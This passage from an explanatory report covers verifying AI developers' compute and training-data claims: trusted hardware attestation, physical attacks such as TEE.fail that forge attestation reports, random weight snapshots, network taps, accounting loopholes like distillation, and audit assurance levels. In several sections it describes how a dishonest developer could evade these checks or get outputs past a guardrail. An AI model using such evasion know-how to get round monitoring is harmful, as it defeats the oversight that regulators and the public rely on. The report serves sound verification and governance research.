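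Most AI training runs on GPUs, which long had no such protection. NVIDIA's H100 was the first commercial GPU with a confidential mode, in which the chip proves its identity and encrypts the data it exchanges with the server's main processor. This mode works with a TEE on that processor.

| Hardware | What it can sign about a training run | What its signature leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| TPM | The software the server started with, and any hashes that this software passes on | Whether somebody interfered with the program as it ran |
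| TEE | The program loaded into the protected area, with hashes of its inputs and outputs | What an unprotected GPU did with the work it received |
| GPU in confidential mode | That the GPU is genuine, which firmware it runs, and that the mode is on | Which training program used the GPU |

A supervisor would therefore want a report from the TEE that also contains the GPU's report.

### Tying a model to its training data

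*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, an early proof of concept that used only a TPM. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, built it with the security start-up Mithril. The TPM measures the server's software, then binds the training code, the data and the amount of computation to the hash of the resulting weights. The prototype handles only fine-tuning on publicly available data, and only on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft also supplies the TPM, which is virtual, so the supervisor has to trust Microsoft too. At the time, no third party had audited AICert.

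A hash of the data cannot show that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, although Aguirre and Millet write that a verifier could use the system to confirm this. They concede later in the article that the project does not yet detect poisoned datasets or models.

A more complete system combines Intel's TDX with an H100. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, had to deal with training sets too large for protected memory. Such a dataset stays on an ordinary disk, where the developer could replace a document after the program had hashed it. Their program therefore hashes each document at the moment it reads it. Training usually takes documents in random order, so the program combines the hashes by multiplication, which gives the same result in any order:

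dataset hash = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n), modulo a large prime

Each hash also includes the document's number, so the developer cannot secretly swap one document for another when the program asks for it.

A single undeclared document changes the hash, so this system can reveal additions too small for the statistical tests in Proof-of-Training-Data to detect. It can also attest the result of a filtering or counting program without disclosing the data.

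Chantasantitam and colleagues trained the small version of GPT-2 in about seven hours. Hashing each document as it was read slowed training by 5.6%. When the dataset fitted into protected memory, the program had to hash it only once, and the slowdown was 0.014%. For fine-tuning models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters, the slowdown was at most 2.3%. It was 38% for data preparation, because the computer does so little work on each document that hashing takes up much of the time. These figures exclude the slowdown from the TEE itself, since the comparison runs also took place inside one.

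### Attesting a test result

The same approach can protect both sides in a safety test, by keeping the auditor from copying the developer's weights and the developer from training on the auditor's questions. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which each side checks an enclave's attestation, then uploads its files, encrypted so that only the enclave can open them. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, signed together with hashes of the model, the test code and the questions.

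Customers can later use the model through another enclave, which loads only weights whose hash matches the one in the audit and signs each answer it returns. For closed models, this would largely establish that the model customers use is the one that was audited.

Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks using Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on ordinary processors without a GPU. The model produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU. The price per 100,000 tokens was $5.80, compared with $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without an enclave and $0.12 on the GPU. Running without a GPU therefore raised the price about 22-fold, and the enclave then slightly more than doubled it. They expected a version on confidential GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU use, which now looks pessimistic.

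The model also had to be compressed to 4-bit numbers to fit in the limited memory. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU. The protocol lets a developer have a compressed copy audited and attest that it came from the full model. A supervisor should be wary of the signed score, because it comes from a model that behaves somewhat differently from the deployed one.

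### Attesting that a safeguard ran

A developer may also want to show that its AI agent uses a guardrail, a program that screens the agent's messages or actions for harmful content. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) put an open-source guardrail in an enclave, where it handles all of the agent's inputs and outputs. The agent's own code stays private. For each answer, the enclave signs the guardrail's measurement and a hash of the user's request and the reply.

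The test used agents built with the open-source program OpenClaw and running GPT-5.1. The verifier detected every change to the guardrail's code, the signed report or the reply. Screening and answering took 25 to 38% longer, and signing took another tenth of a second. The server cost 18.5 times as much as a basic one, but still only 19 cents an hour.

The paper warns developers not to advertise this as proof of safety. One of the guardrails, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe messages in the test. A dishonest developer can study the public code and write an agent that gets harmful answers past it. The agent is unmeasured, so a flaw in the surrounding program might let it bypass the guardrail. The prototype also sent requests to models on other companies' servers, and the attestation does not show how those servers produced their answers.

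### Training on many GPUs

The GPUs in a large training run constantly exchange the model adjustments they compute. In confidential mode, each GPU must encrypt what it sends and decrypt what it receives. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates that n GPUs passing data around a ring need 4(n − 1) rounds of encryption or decryption for each exchange, which is 12 rounds for four GPUs and 28 for eight.

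In experiments by Lee and colleagues, training on four GPUs took 8.7 times as long on average with encryption as without it, and 41.6 times as long for the largest version of GPT-2. Sending fewer, larger messages reduced the GPT-2 figure to about three times. NVIDIA had not yet released the drivers for this kind of training, so the researchers emulated the encryption with their own software.

Measurements on newer hardware are much more encouraging. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports tests on a server with eight B200 GPUs, whose links have built-in support for encryption. With confidential computing on, training took 13% longer for a model with 41 billion parameters and 11% longer for a mixture-of-experts model of similar size. Running a finished model was only 1 to 3% slower with suitable software. Asad and Grunseid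 work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, but they also report less flattering results. Training the 41-billion-parameter model with 8-bit numbers, which is closer to frontier practice, raised the slowdown to 24%.

In the running example, a slowdown of 10 to 13% would add two to three weeks to the 145-day run. But 20,000 chips would fill 2,500 servers of this size, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers. They explain that it could be slow because confidential mode on these machines blocks direct transfers between the network card and the GPU's memory, so the data has to go through the main processor.

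NVIDIA's next-generation system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protected area by encrypting the links among 72 GPUs and 36 processors in one rack. VentureBeat describes it as the first to do so at that scale. The 20,000-chip run would still need about 280 racks. In a talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026), NVIDIA listed attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as a single system among the challenges. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave distributed training to future work, including what a verifier should do if some of the machines are corrupt.

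### Trusting the manufacturer and its firmware

A manufacturer that lost or misused its signing keys could vouch for machines that do not exist. An American regulator may accept this risk, but a foreign government that suspects the manufacturer of working with American intelligence is less likely to. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several companies' hardware, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts, but a flaw in any one company's hardware could then leak the weights and the test questions.

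Firmware, the low-level software built into a device, has also had serious flaws. In February 2025, Google found a weakness in how AMD's chips check updates to their internal instructions, according to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed that someone in control of a server's software could forge AMD attestation reports without physical access to the machine.

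Manufacturers can repair many such flaws, and a verifier can reject reports from machines with outdated firmware. But an update cannot replace a leaked root secret that is built into the chip. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the secret from which one generation of AMD server chips derives its attestation keys. A cautious supervisor would therefore stop accepting reports from that generation.

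### Physical attacks

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) mainly protect a cloud customer from other software on a rented server, including the cloud company's own. In AI supervision, however, the developer being supervised may own the server and so have physical access to it. Since 2024, researchers have published several attacks that require such access.

The BadRAM attack, disclosed in December 2024, required about $10 of equipment and access to a server's memory modules. On Intel's TEEs, it revealed only patterns of memory use. On AMD's, it let an attacker manipulate remote attestation and so change a supposedly protected virtual machine unnoticed, as heise online's *BadRAM* explains. AMD rated the severity as medium and released new firmware. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* also recommends physical security and memory modules that lock their configuration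 data. Attestation reports now include a field that shows whether the server has passed a check for this kind of manipulation.

The same researchers soon got past the check with their next attack, Battering RAM, which uses a small device fitted to the memory. The device cost less than 50 euros to build, according to KU Leuven, where several of the researchers are based. The attack broke both Intel's older SGX enclaves and AMD's SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), AMD replied that it planned no fix because SEV-SNP was never meant to withstand such attacks.

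TEE.fail, an attack from October 2025, matters most for AI because it works on servers with DDR5 memory, which current machines use. CyberInsider reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000, partly because the researchers bought second-hand components. The attacker also needs control of the operating system's core, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), but a developer already has that control on its own servers.

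The researchers extracted secret attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025), they said the keys could also be used against NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, allowing an attacker to run AI workloads without any TEE protection. NVIDIA's system relies on the main processor's TEE, so it has the same weakness. Intel responded in *TEE.fail* (2025) that its products are still not designed to resist such physical attacks, and SecurityWeek reports that AMD took the same position.

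With a stolen key, a developer could produce a validly signed report that the agreed program trained on the declared dataset when the server had done something else. A frontier developer could easily afford the $1,000 attack. Chantasantitam and colleagues explicitly exclude physical attacks from their security analysis, although their system uses one of the TEEs that TEE.fail broke.

A supervisor could make forgery harder by registering the keys of every server in the cluster. To hide a large amount of computation, the developer would then probably have to steal keys from many machines, which would involve more staff and raise the risk of exposure. Registration helps less with verifying the claim about training data, because servers in a training run share their adjustments to the model, so a single compromised machine could feed banned material into it.

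### Protecting the machines

Battering RAM and TEE.fail both work because current TEEs encrypt the same data at the same memory address identically each time. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that an older Intel design for consumer computers resisted such attacks by varying the encryption with every write. Doing the same in server chips would address the cause, but it requires new hardware, so it would not help with the machines developers already own.

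Until then, the main defence is to keep people away from the memory. *TEE Anchor* notes that tightly guarded data centres are better protected, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to assure customers that their virtual machine is running in a particular data centre. This suits a developer that rents servers from an independent cloud company better than one that owns the data centre and employs its guards.

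Outside inspectors could open a random sample of servers and look for added devices. If the developer had altered 25 of its 2,500 servers, inspectors who opened 250 would find at least one altered server about 93% of the time, provided the devices were still there. But a stolen key remains useful after the thief has removed the device, so inspectors in June may find no sign of a theft in March.

Tamper-evident housings could close that gap. Before the developer can attack the hardware, an inspector would seal each server in a case that shows visible damage if opened. The seals would have to survive ordinary maintenance, because a large cluster constantly needs repairs. An inspector might have to be present whenever a technician replaced a memory module. The seals would also have to be impossible for the developer to copy.

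Open hardware, meaning chips with published designs, would reduce the need to trust the manufacturer. Experts from rival countries could examine the design for hidden weaknesses. They would also need evidence that the factory had followed it, which they could get, for example, by taking randomly chosen chips apart and comparing them with the design. An open design would not by itself stop an owner from attacking the memory. Open hardware seems more realistic for simple monitoring devices than for GPUs, which contain tens of billions of transistors and whose designs are valuable trade secrets.

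## Finding computation the developer did not declare

A supervisor can use logs, replay, zero-knowledge proofs and trusted hardware to check the training runs that the developer has declared. To accept the compute claim, the supervisor also needs evidence that the developer trained nothing else, whether in another building or on the same machines between declared jobs.

### Why a negative claim is harder to verify

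A developer can show that it trained a model by producing the model and its records, but it has no comparable way to show that it trained nothing else, because evidence of a hidden run would be somewhere the verifier hasn't looked. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a survey led from Oxford, describes how arms inspectors and others handle this problem. They start by testing the specific claims in the other side's declaration, and they search separately for omissions. AI verifiers can also use the fact that computing power is finite, since every chip-hour they tie to a declared job is one the developer could not have spent on a hidden one.

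The verifier can then check the negative claim by comparing the computation it can account for with the total the developer's chips could perform. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second, as in the running example. In a year they can perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations. If the verifier accounts for 90% of that, the remaining 10% is enough for an undeclared run of more than 10^26 operations. To rule out such a run, the verifier has to account for more than 92%. The 6% error that Dean and Larsen thought achievable for their company-wide database would leave 7.6 × 10^25 operations unaccounted for. With a million chips, the verifier could tolerate an error of only 0.8%. The comparison also depends on knowing how many chips exist, and Harack and colleagues warn that secret chip production would make it misleading.

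*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into four questions. Did the declared work happen as described? Did it comply with the rules? Did the known data centres do anything else? Are there other data centres? A dishonest developer will choose the kind of cheating least likely to be discovered, so a set of checks is only about as good as its weakest part. If replay would expose 99% of false training records but searches would find only 20% of hidden data centres, the developer will use a hidden data centre, and the supervisor will have about a 20% chance of finding it.

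### Weight snapshots at random times

Shavit designed a system for this problem in 2023, with measures on the chip, in the data centre and in the supply chain.

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so each chip in a training run holds a portion of the weights, called a shard. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware pauses the chip at random moments, copies the shard to ordinary storage and hashes it. The chip keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The timing has to be random because a developer that knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each pause.

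For every hash the verifier finds, the developer must supply the matching shard and a training transcript that leads to it. The verifier checks the transcript by rerunning parts of the training on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Two different training runs are very unlikely to produce the same shard, which contains millions of numbers or more. A developer that trained a forbidden model therefore has to disclose the run, forge a transcript, or leave the hash unexplained. Developers must keep transcripts of small runs too, because one shard does not show how large the model was or how long it had been trained.

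The verifier also needs to know who owns which chips. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips of the required kind. Shavit proposes counting the chips as they leave these factories, following them through packaging and sale, and listing every owner in a directory. If chips disappeared on the way, whoever held them last would be responsible.

Inspectors then choose chips from the directory at random. They confirm each chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for tampering, either in the data centre or at a neutral site. Shavit assumes that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's security features, but expects most attacks of this kind to leave visible damage. That expectation may not hold for the attacks on server memory described in the previous section, because the attacker can remove the equipment afterwards.

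### How many chips to inspect

Let C be the number of chips the developer owns, and let a be the number of operations one chip performs per day. The forbidden run takes H operations and lasts T days. Each chip saves f snapshots per day on average, and inspectors come every m days. The chance that a randomly chosen chip took part in the run and holds a snapshot of it is then at least

q = H ÷ (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−f × m))

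The first part is the share of the chips that the run needs, and the bracket is the chance that such a chip has saved at least one snapshot since the last inspection. To catch the run with probability p, inspectors must check s chips on each visit:

s = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q) × m ÷ T

In one of Shavit's examples, the developer owns 100,000 H100 chips and spends a year on a run of 9.9 × 10^24 operations. Each chip performs 8.64 × 10^19 operations per day and saves 0.1 snapshots per day, and inspectors come every 30 days. The run needs about 314 chips, or 0.314% of the stock. A chip in the run has a 95% chance of holding a snapshot, so q is 0.298%. For a 90% chance of detection,

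ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − 0.00298) ≈ 771

so inspectors need to check about 771 chips a year, or 63 per visit.

The 90% chance of detection applies to the whole year. On any one visit, the inspectors have only about a 17% chance of finding the run, so it could be far advanced before they find it. To have a 90% chance on each visit, they would have to check 771 chips every 30 days, or about 9,400 a year. The developer gains little by using fewer chips for longer, because the inspectors then get more visits. Shavit calculates that doing so improves the developer's chance of escaping detection by less than 5%.

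The guarantee also covers only runs at least twice as large as the legal limit. A snapshot taken before the run reaches the limit shows nothing forbidden, so H includes only the operations after that point. To catch runs of 10^26 operations with this probability, a supervisor would have to set the limit at 5 × 10^25, which roughly doubles the number of inspections.

Shavit's hardware figures date from 2023. The next table applies the formula to larger stocks, faster chips and the running example's 10^26 operations, using Shavit's assumption that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year.

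| Operations past the limit | Chips in the stock | Operations per chip per second | Inspections per year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 100,000 | 10^15 | 771 | 1 |
| 10^26 | 1 million | 10^15 | 763 | 1 |
| 10^26 | 10 million | 10^15 | 7,600 | 8 |
| 10^26 | 10 million | 3 × 10^15 | 23,000 | 23 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 10 million | 3 × 10^15 | 232,000 | 232 |

The last row is Shavit's own estimate of what it would take to search the world's chips for a run of about 10^25 operations. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021. Ten million chips is probably too few for 2026, since *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites an estimate that NVIDIA alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023. But the number of inspections grows only in proportion to the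 number of chips, so even 50 million of the faster chips would need about 115 inspectors for a run of 10^26 operations. Shavit assumes, however, that every chip runs at its full advertised speed. At the running example's 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the run in the first row would need more chips, so about 308 inspections would be enough.

Getting the chips to take snapshots at all therefore looks like a bigger obstacle than the number of inspectors. The scheme needs firmware that the owner cannot replace, but Shavit notes that many of the hundreds of thousands of AI chips sold by 2023 lacked the necessary security features, and governments might be unable to upgrade or even locate them. The firmware also has to identify which part of memory holds the weights. It can't reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computation, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to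 be exempt at first, and the guarantee would cover only the rest. Several companies could also pool a few chips each for a joint run, so Shavit suggests that an international verifier should treat all owners as one.

Finally, the scheme depends on transcript checks that can defeat a forger with ample computing power, which Shavit leaves as an open problem.

### Watching the cables instead of the chips

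Designs that need no new chips monitor what goes into and out of the machines. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes such a system for two rival states that each expect the other to cheat and spy. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, and also helped design the monitoring device mentioned earlier that works without mutually trusted processors. The proposal is a working draft, published to invite corrections.

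The system would work like this:

1. Guards, sensors and inspections close off a group of servers, so that data can enter and leave only through monitored cables. For a service that answers customers' requests, a group might contain a few hundred AI chips.
2. A network tap, which is a device that copies the traffic on a cable, hashes everything that passes and sends only the hashes to the verifier. A glass splitter gives the developer the same output, so it can confirm that the tap is sending nothing else.
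3. The developer stores the traffic, or keeps the means to reproduce it, and writes a list of which job produced which part.
4. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The developer feeds the matching data into a sealed auditing room inside its own data centre.
5. At least three separate computers in that room repeat the work. The developer trusts one of them, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. A verdict leaves the room only if they agree, and by default it contains little more than the hashes they checked.

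An undeclared job would show up as outgoing traffic that no declared job can reproduce. The verifier could also compare the amount of declared work with how much the chips should have been able to do in that time.

The verifier could also fill a server's memory with random data, then request pieces of it at unpredictable moments and time the replies. If something else occupied the memory, the server would have to fetch the missing pieces from another machine, which takes one or two microseconds instead of about 0.1. Filling the working memory of a whole group would take tens of minutes, and filling its disks would take hours. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that such timing can distinguish one server's memory from another's over a network.

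The two sides do not need a computer chip that both trust. Cankaya points out that nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Here, both sides need to inspect only physical parts, such as glass splitters, one-way optical links and enclosures. The auditing room still needs fast AI chips to repeat the work, but a simpler, better protected computer sends them only the inputs and compares their results with the expected answers itself, so a compromised chip cannot simply return the expected answer.

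A developer might try to send data past the taps by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks holding such leaks below a few kilobits per second is much more realistic than stopping them entirely. At one kilobit per second, extracting a model with a trillion 8-bit weights would take about 250 years. But the same link could carry about 20 words per second, so a developer might still get useful answers out of a hidden model. The draft lists how much covert use a given leak would allow among its open questions.

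Large training runs are harder to monitor than customer requests because the chips exchange enormous amounts of data with one another. The verifier would have to enclose the entire cluster or tap its much faster internal links, and engineers are still testing whether they can split those signals without disrupting them. Nobody has built the complete system. Cankaya wants it to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install, but the draft doesn't yet have measurements to support these targets.

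A hash that doesn't match might mean cheating, a software bug or a faulty chip. If the verifier excuses mismatches as malfunctions, the developer can disguise cheating as one, but if the verifier treats every mismatch as cheating, the agreement will soon collapse. The two sides would need to test the equipment beforehand to learn which false alarms are common, and agree on a procedure for investigating any other mismatch.

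### Six layers of evidence

Network taps are one of six "layers" in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Each layer is meant to verify compliance on its own if fully built, so that several layers can back each other up.

| Layer | How it could expose undeclared work | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip signs a record of every job and its owner cannot suppress one | Partial versions exist, but robust ones may need new chips | Makers put speed before security, and owners control the machines |
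| Network taps | Traffic does not fit the declared jobs | Not yet built or tested for this purpose | The strongest versions need redesigned networking hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Chips use more power or time than the declared jobs need | Sensors exist, but the analysis is unsolved | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report a violation | Could start soon | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
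| Interviews with staff | Answers contradict one another | Could start soon | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted messages reveal a hidden site | Already in use | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Mistakes are most expensive in features built into the chips, because makers usually can't repair a hardware flaw, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors can go onto chips already in use, but a precise system might need millions of devices, one per chip. One device per rack would be cheaper but have a larger margin of error.

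Harack and colleagues similarly think that developers of verification equipment could design, build and install devices outside the chips after perhaps several months of focused work, whereas new features inside chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's hardware. They conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort, and possibly sooner. Cankaya's target of weeks or months is shorter partly because it covers only installing equipment that engineers have already tested, while Harack and colleagues also allow time for research and for building the data centre in which both sides would examine the evidence.

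Harack and colleagues want to put that data centre on a neutral site that the parties build and guard together. Cankaya prefers an auditing room inside each of the developer's facilities, so that confidential data never has to leave, even in encrypted form. Developers would probably accept this more easily, but it means protecting many rooms, and a leak of a few bits from any of them could matter.

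### Data centres that nobody declared

Taps and sensors work only where somebody has installed them. To find a hidden site, a verifier would have to track chips from the factory, as Shavit proposes, or rely on people and outside observation. Satellites can photograph large buildings and detect their heat. Suppliers know who bought specialised cooling and power equipment, and financial audits can reveal spending beyond what the declared sites would require. A national regulator, unlike a foreign government, can demand many of these records by law.

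None of these sources is reliable alone, but avoiding one can expose the developer to another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of a state that hides a data centre underwater to escape satellites. Few companies know how to build underwater data centres, and their employees could report the project.

Two trends could make hidden computation harder to find. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several smaller sites, and Harack and colleagues conservatively assume that doing so will eventually cause little loss of efficiency. Verifiers could then no longer look only for very large buildings. AI may also reduce the number of people who know about a run. GPT-4's developers named 287 contributors and Gemini's named 1,254, but a secret project might need far fewer if AI systems do most of the engineering.

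### Pilots in 2026

Engineers have begun to test parts of these designs on real hardware. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the company is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR, the method for replaying a model's answers, on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. It is also working on power analysis and memory wiping. The start-up Lucid Computing has fitted racks of H100 servers with monitoring equipment for a government-funded red team, which tries to defeat the checks. The red team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures.

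Amodo's announcement contains no results from either project. Even good results would mainly concern declared machines at the scale of a few racks. Lucid's testbed is especially valuable because the red team is independent, and a check that works for its designers may fail against somebody trying to get around it.

An earlier demonstration addressed the narrower question of what a known machine is doing. Cankaya describes an automated inspector by Hausenloy and Li, based on the AI model Claude, that uses measurements such as power, memory use and temperature to judge whether chips are training a model or running a finished one, and how large the model is. This could help a verifier choose which machines to examine. However, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats such classification as a supplement to other checks because the measurements are too coarse to show compliance with most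 rules.

### Which computation counts towards a model

Even if a verifier found every operation, the supervisor would still need a rule for assigning operations to models. The compute claim in the running example is that training took at most 10^26 operations, and a developer can meet that limit by choosing which operations to count as training.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that the count should include all the computation the developer used on a project, including for discarded versions of the model and for preparing data. It criticises guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which recommends leaving out discarded branches and repeated computation. The stricter rule is harder to apply because companies do general research that later benefits many models, and the paper accepts that some cases will remain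 ambiguous.

The biggest loophole is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability with far less computation. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million, excluding the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, one of V3's teachers.

Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a teacher model and 2 × 10^25 to train a student model. Each run is below the limit of 10^26, but the project used at least 1.1 × 10^26. The computation used to generate the teacher's outputs should count too, although a rule that mentions only "training" might not cover it.

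Merging, in which a developer combines the weights of two related models without further training, raises the same problem. If the developer spends 6 × 10^25 operations on a base model and then 3 × 10^25 on each of two specialised versions, no single sequence of training exceeds 9 × 10^25, but the merged model depends on 1.2 × 10^26 operations, counting the shared base once. Casper and colleagues don't discuss merging specifically, but their principle of counting the whole project would give the higher figure.

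The proposal exempts models and data that other organisations have released openly, because the computation used to produce them is often unknown and anybody can use them. It would still count anything the same developer released within, say, the previous six months, so that a developer could not publish a half-finished model and then continue from it without counting the earlier computation. Companies working together under a contract would count as one developer. Developers could still avoid these rules by waiting seven months or by cooperating without a contract, so regulators would probably need some discretion.

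Casper and colleagues would also exempt work done only to make a model safer, such as training it to refuse criminal requests, so that developers aren't penalised for it. The developer would have to justify each exemption in an itemised report that auditors can check. The researchers recommend a separate limit on cost, because a developer can reduce its computation by paying people to write training data. When a developer buys answers from another company's model, it may not know how much computation they took, but the invoice shows what it paid.

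Distillation can also hide undeclared computation. A developer could train a teacher on secret chips, have it write a dataset, and then openly train a student on that dataset. The student's transcript would be accurate, its weights would match every snapshot, and its declared computation could be well below the limit. To catch this, a verifier would have to ask where each large dataset came from and, if a model wrote it, demand that model's transcript. If the developer said it had bought the text or hired people to write it, the verifier could check for the payments.

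## What an outside auditor can attest

Tracing a payment for training data is ordinary work for an auditor, as are many other checks a supervisor might want. An independent firm can examine the developer's records, question its staff and sign a statement of its findings. The supervisor has to trust the auditor's competence and honesty, and needs to read the statement closely, because auditors word it to cover only what they checked.

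### How an attestation engagement works

Accountants call this kind of work an attestation engagement. It has four steps:

1. The developer's management makes a written claim, such as that training took at most 10^26 operations.
2. The two sides fix the criteria, which are the rules for deciding whether the claim is true. Here they would specify which operations count and how to estimate any that nobody measured.
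3. The auditor gathers evidence by inspecting records, recomputing figures, testing samples and interviewing staff.
4. The auditor signs an opinion that names the claim, the criteria, the period and the level of confidence.

The opinion can be unfavourable. A qualified opinion accepts the claim with stated exceptions, an adverse opinion rejects it, and a disclaimer means the auditor couldn't get enough evidence to decide. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors already do. Several of its contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and would gain from more auditing.

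### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors in other industries usually offer one of two levels of confidence. For limited assurance, they mostly ask questions and check whether the figures are plausible. They then report that nothing came to their attention to suggest the claim is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the higher level, they test the underlying records and state that the claim is correct in all material respects. Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty.

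An error is material if it could change the decision of someone who relies on the claim. If a developer reports 5 × 10^25 operations against a limit of 10^26, an error of 10^23 hardly matters. If it reports 9.995 × 10^25, the same error could mean the true total is over the limit.

To give limited assurance on the compute claim, an auditor might read the training log, ask the engineers about it, and consider whether the chip-hours are plausible for a model of that size. To give reasonable assurance, the auditor would have to recompute the total from the cluster's job records and trace a sample of entries to documents that the training team doesn't control.

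Both levels are better at finding honest mistakes than fraud. Brundage and colleagues describe a persistent "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public believes an audit rules out fraud while auditors see their task as more modest. This gap is a particular problem for a supervisor that suspects the developer cheats whenever it can get away with it.

### A good rule and a rule that people followed

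Auditors often examine controls, which are procedures meant to prevent or catch errors. One example is a rule that no model goes into service until the testing team has approved that exact version. An auditor can attest that this control was well designed on a particular date by reading the rule and trying to release an untested model on a copy of the release system. To attest that the control worked from March to August, the auditor needs evidence from the whole period.

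SOC 2 reports, which many software and cloud companies commission, make this distinction explicit. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period, typically several months to a year. A developer with a well-designed rule that its engineers routinely ignore could pass a Type 1 audit but fail a Type 2 audit.

As with replay, a random sample would probably expose a habit of skipping the safety test but miss a single untested update. But if the developer released only a few hundred updates, the auditor could use a program to compare every release with the test records.

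Even a Type 2 report describes the past. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. They propose that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse automatically after a material change. They acknowledge that there is no consensus yet on how large a change must be to count as material.

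### Four levels of assurance for frontier AI

The same paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust. The costs below are rough estimates, and the readiness dates for the top two levels assume significant investment.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the auditor could miss | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
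| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks, $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of the model through an API, with safety filters on or off; its reasoning traces; written statements from the company | Practices that differ from the documents, undeclared runs, any deliberate concealment | Feasible, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Samples of logs, records of how the company allocates computation, decision records, interviews across the company | Undeclared runs, long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
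| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | All models and their weights, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Compromised monitoring equipment, collusion among several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Inspections at short notice, hardware attestation, several independent audit teams | Unknown methods of evasion, compromised chip supply | Possibly late 2027 |

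At AAL-1, auditors largely accept the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, they gather direct evidence but still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them and that the areas they sample are typical. An AAL-3 audit should expose most concealment, including large undeclared training runs if the records of computation are good enough. At AAL-4, auditors assume a determined and well-funded cheat. Brundage and colleagues suggest this level for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

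The top two levels rely on the technical mechanisms described earlier. AAL-3 requires cryptographic records of training, and AAL-4 adds hardware attestation and tests for tampering. The late 2027 date looks optimistic, since researchers have yet to prove a frontier training run and have repeatedly broken the trusted hardware in today's servers.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that the best existing practice reached AAL-1. They counted METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first examples, but acknowledged that work at this level would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. An AAL-2 audit would add about 1% to the cost of a $100 million training run. Embedding evaluators inside companies, as Amodei proposes, could provide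 much of the access AAL-2 requires.

The higher levels also cover more of the company. An auditor who examines only one product may be right about it and still give a misleading impression of the developer. For example, the public model might be well controlled while staff use an internal model with far wider permissions.

### What an auditor could sign today

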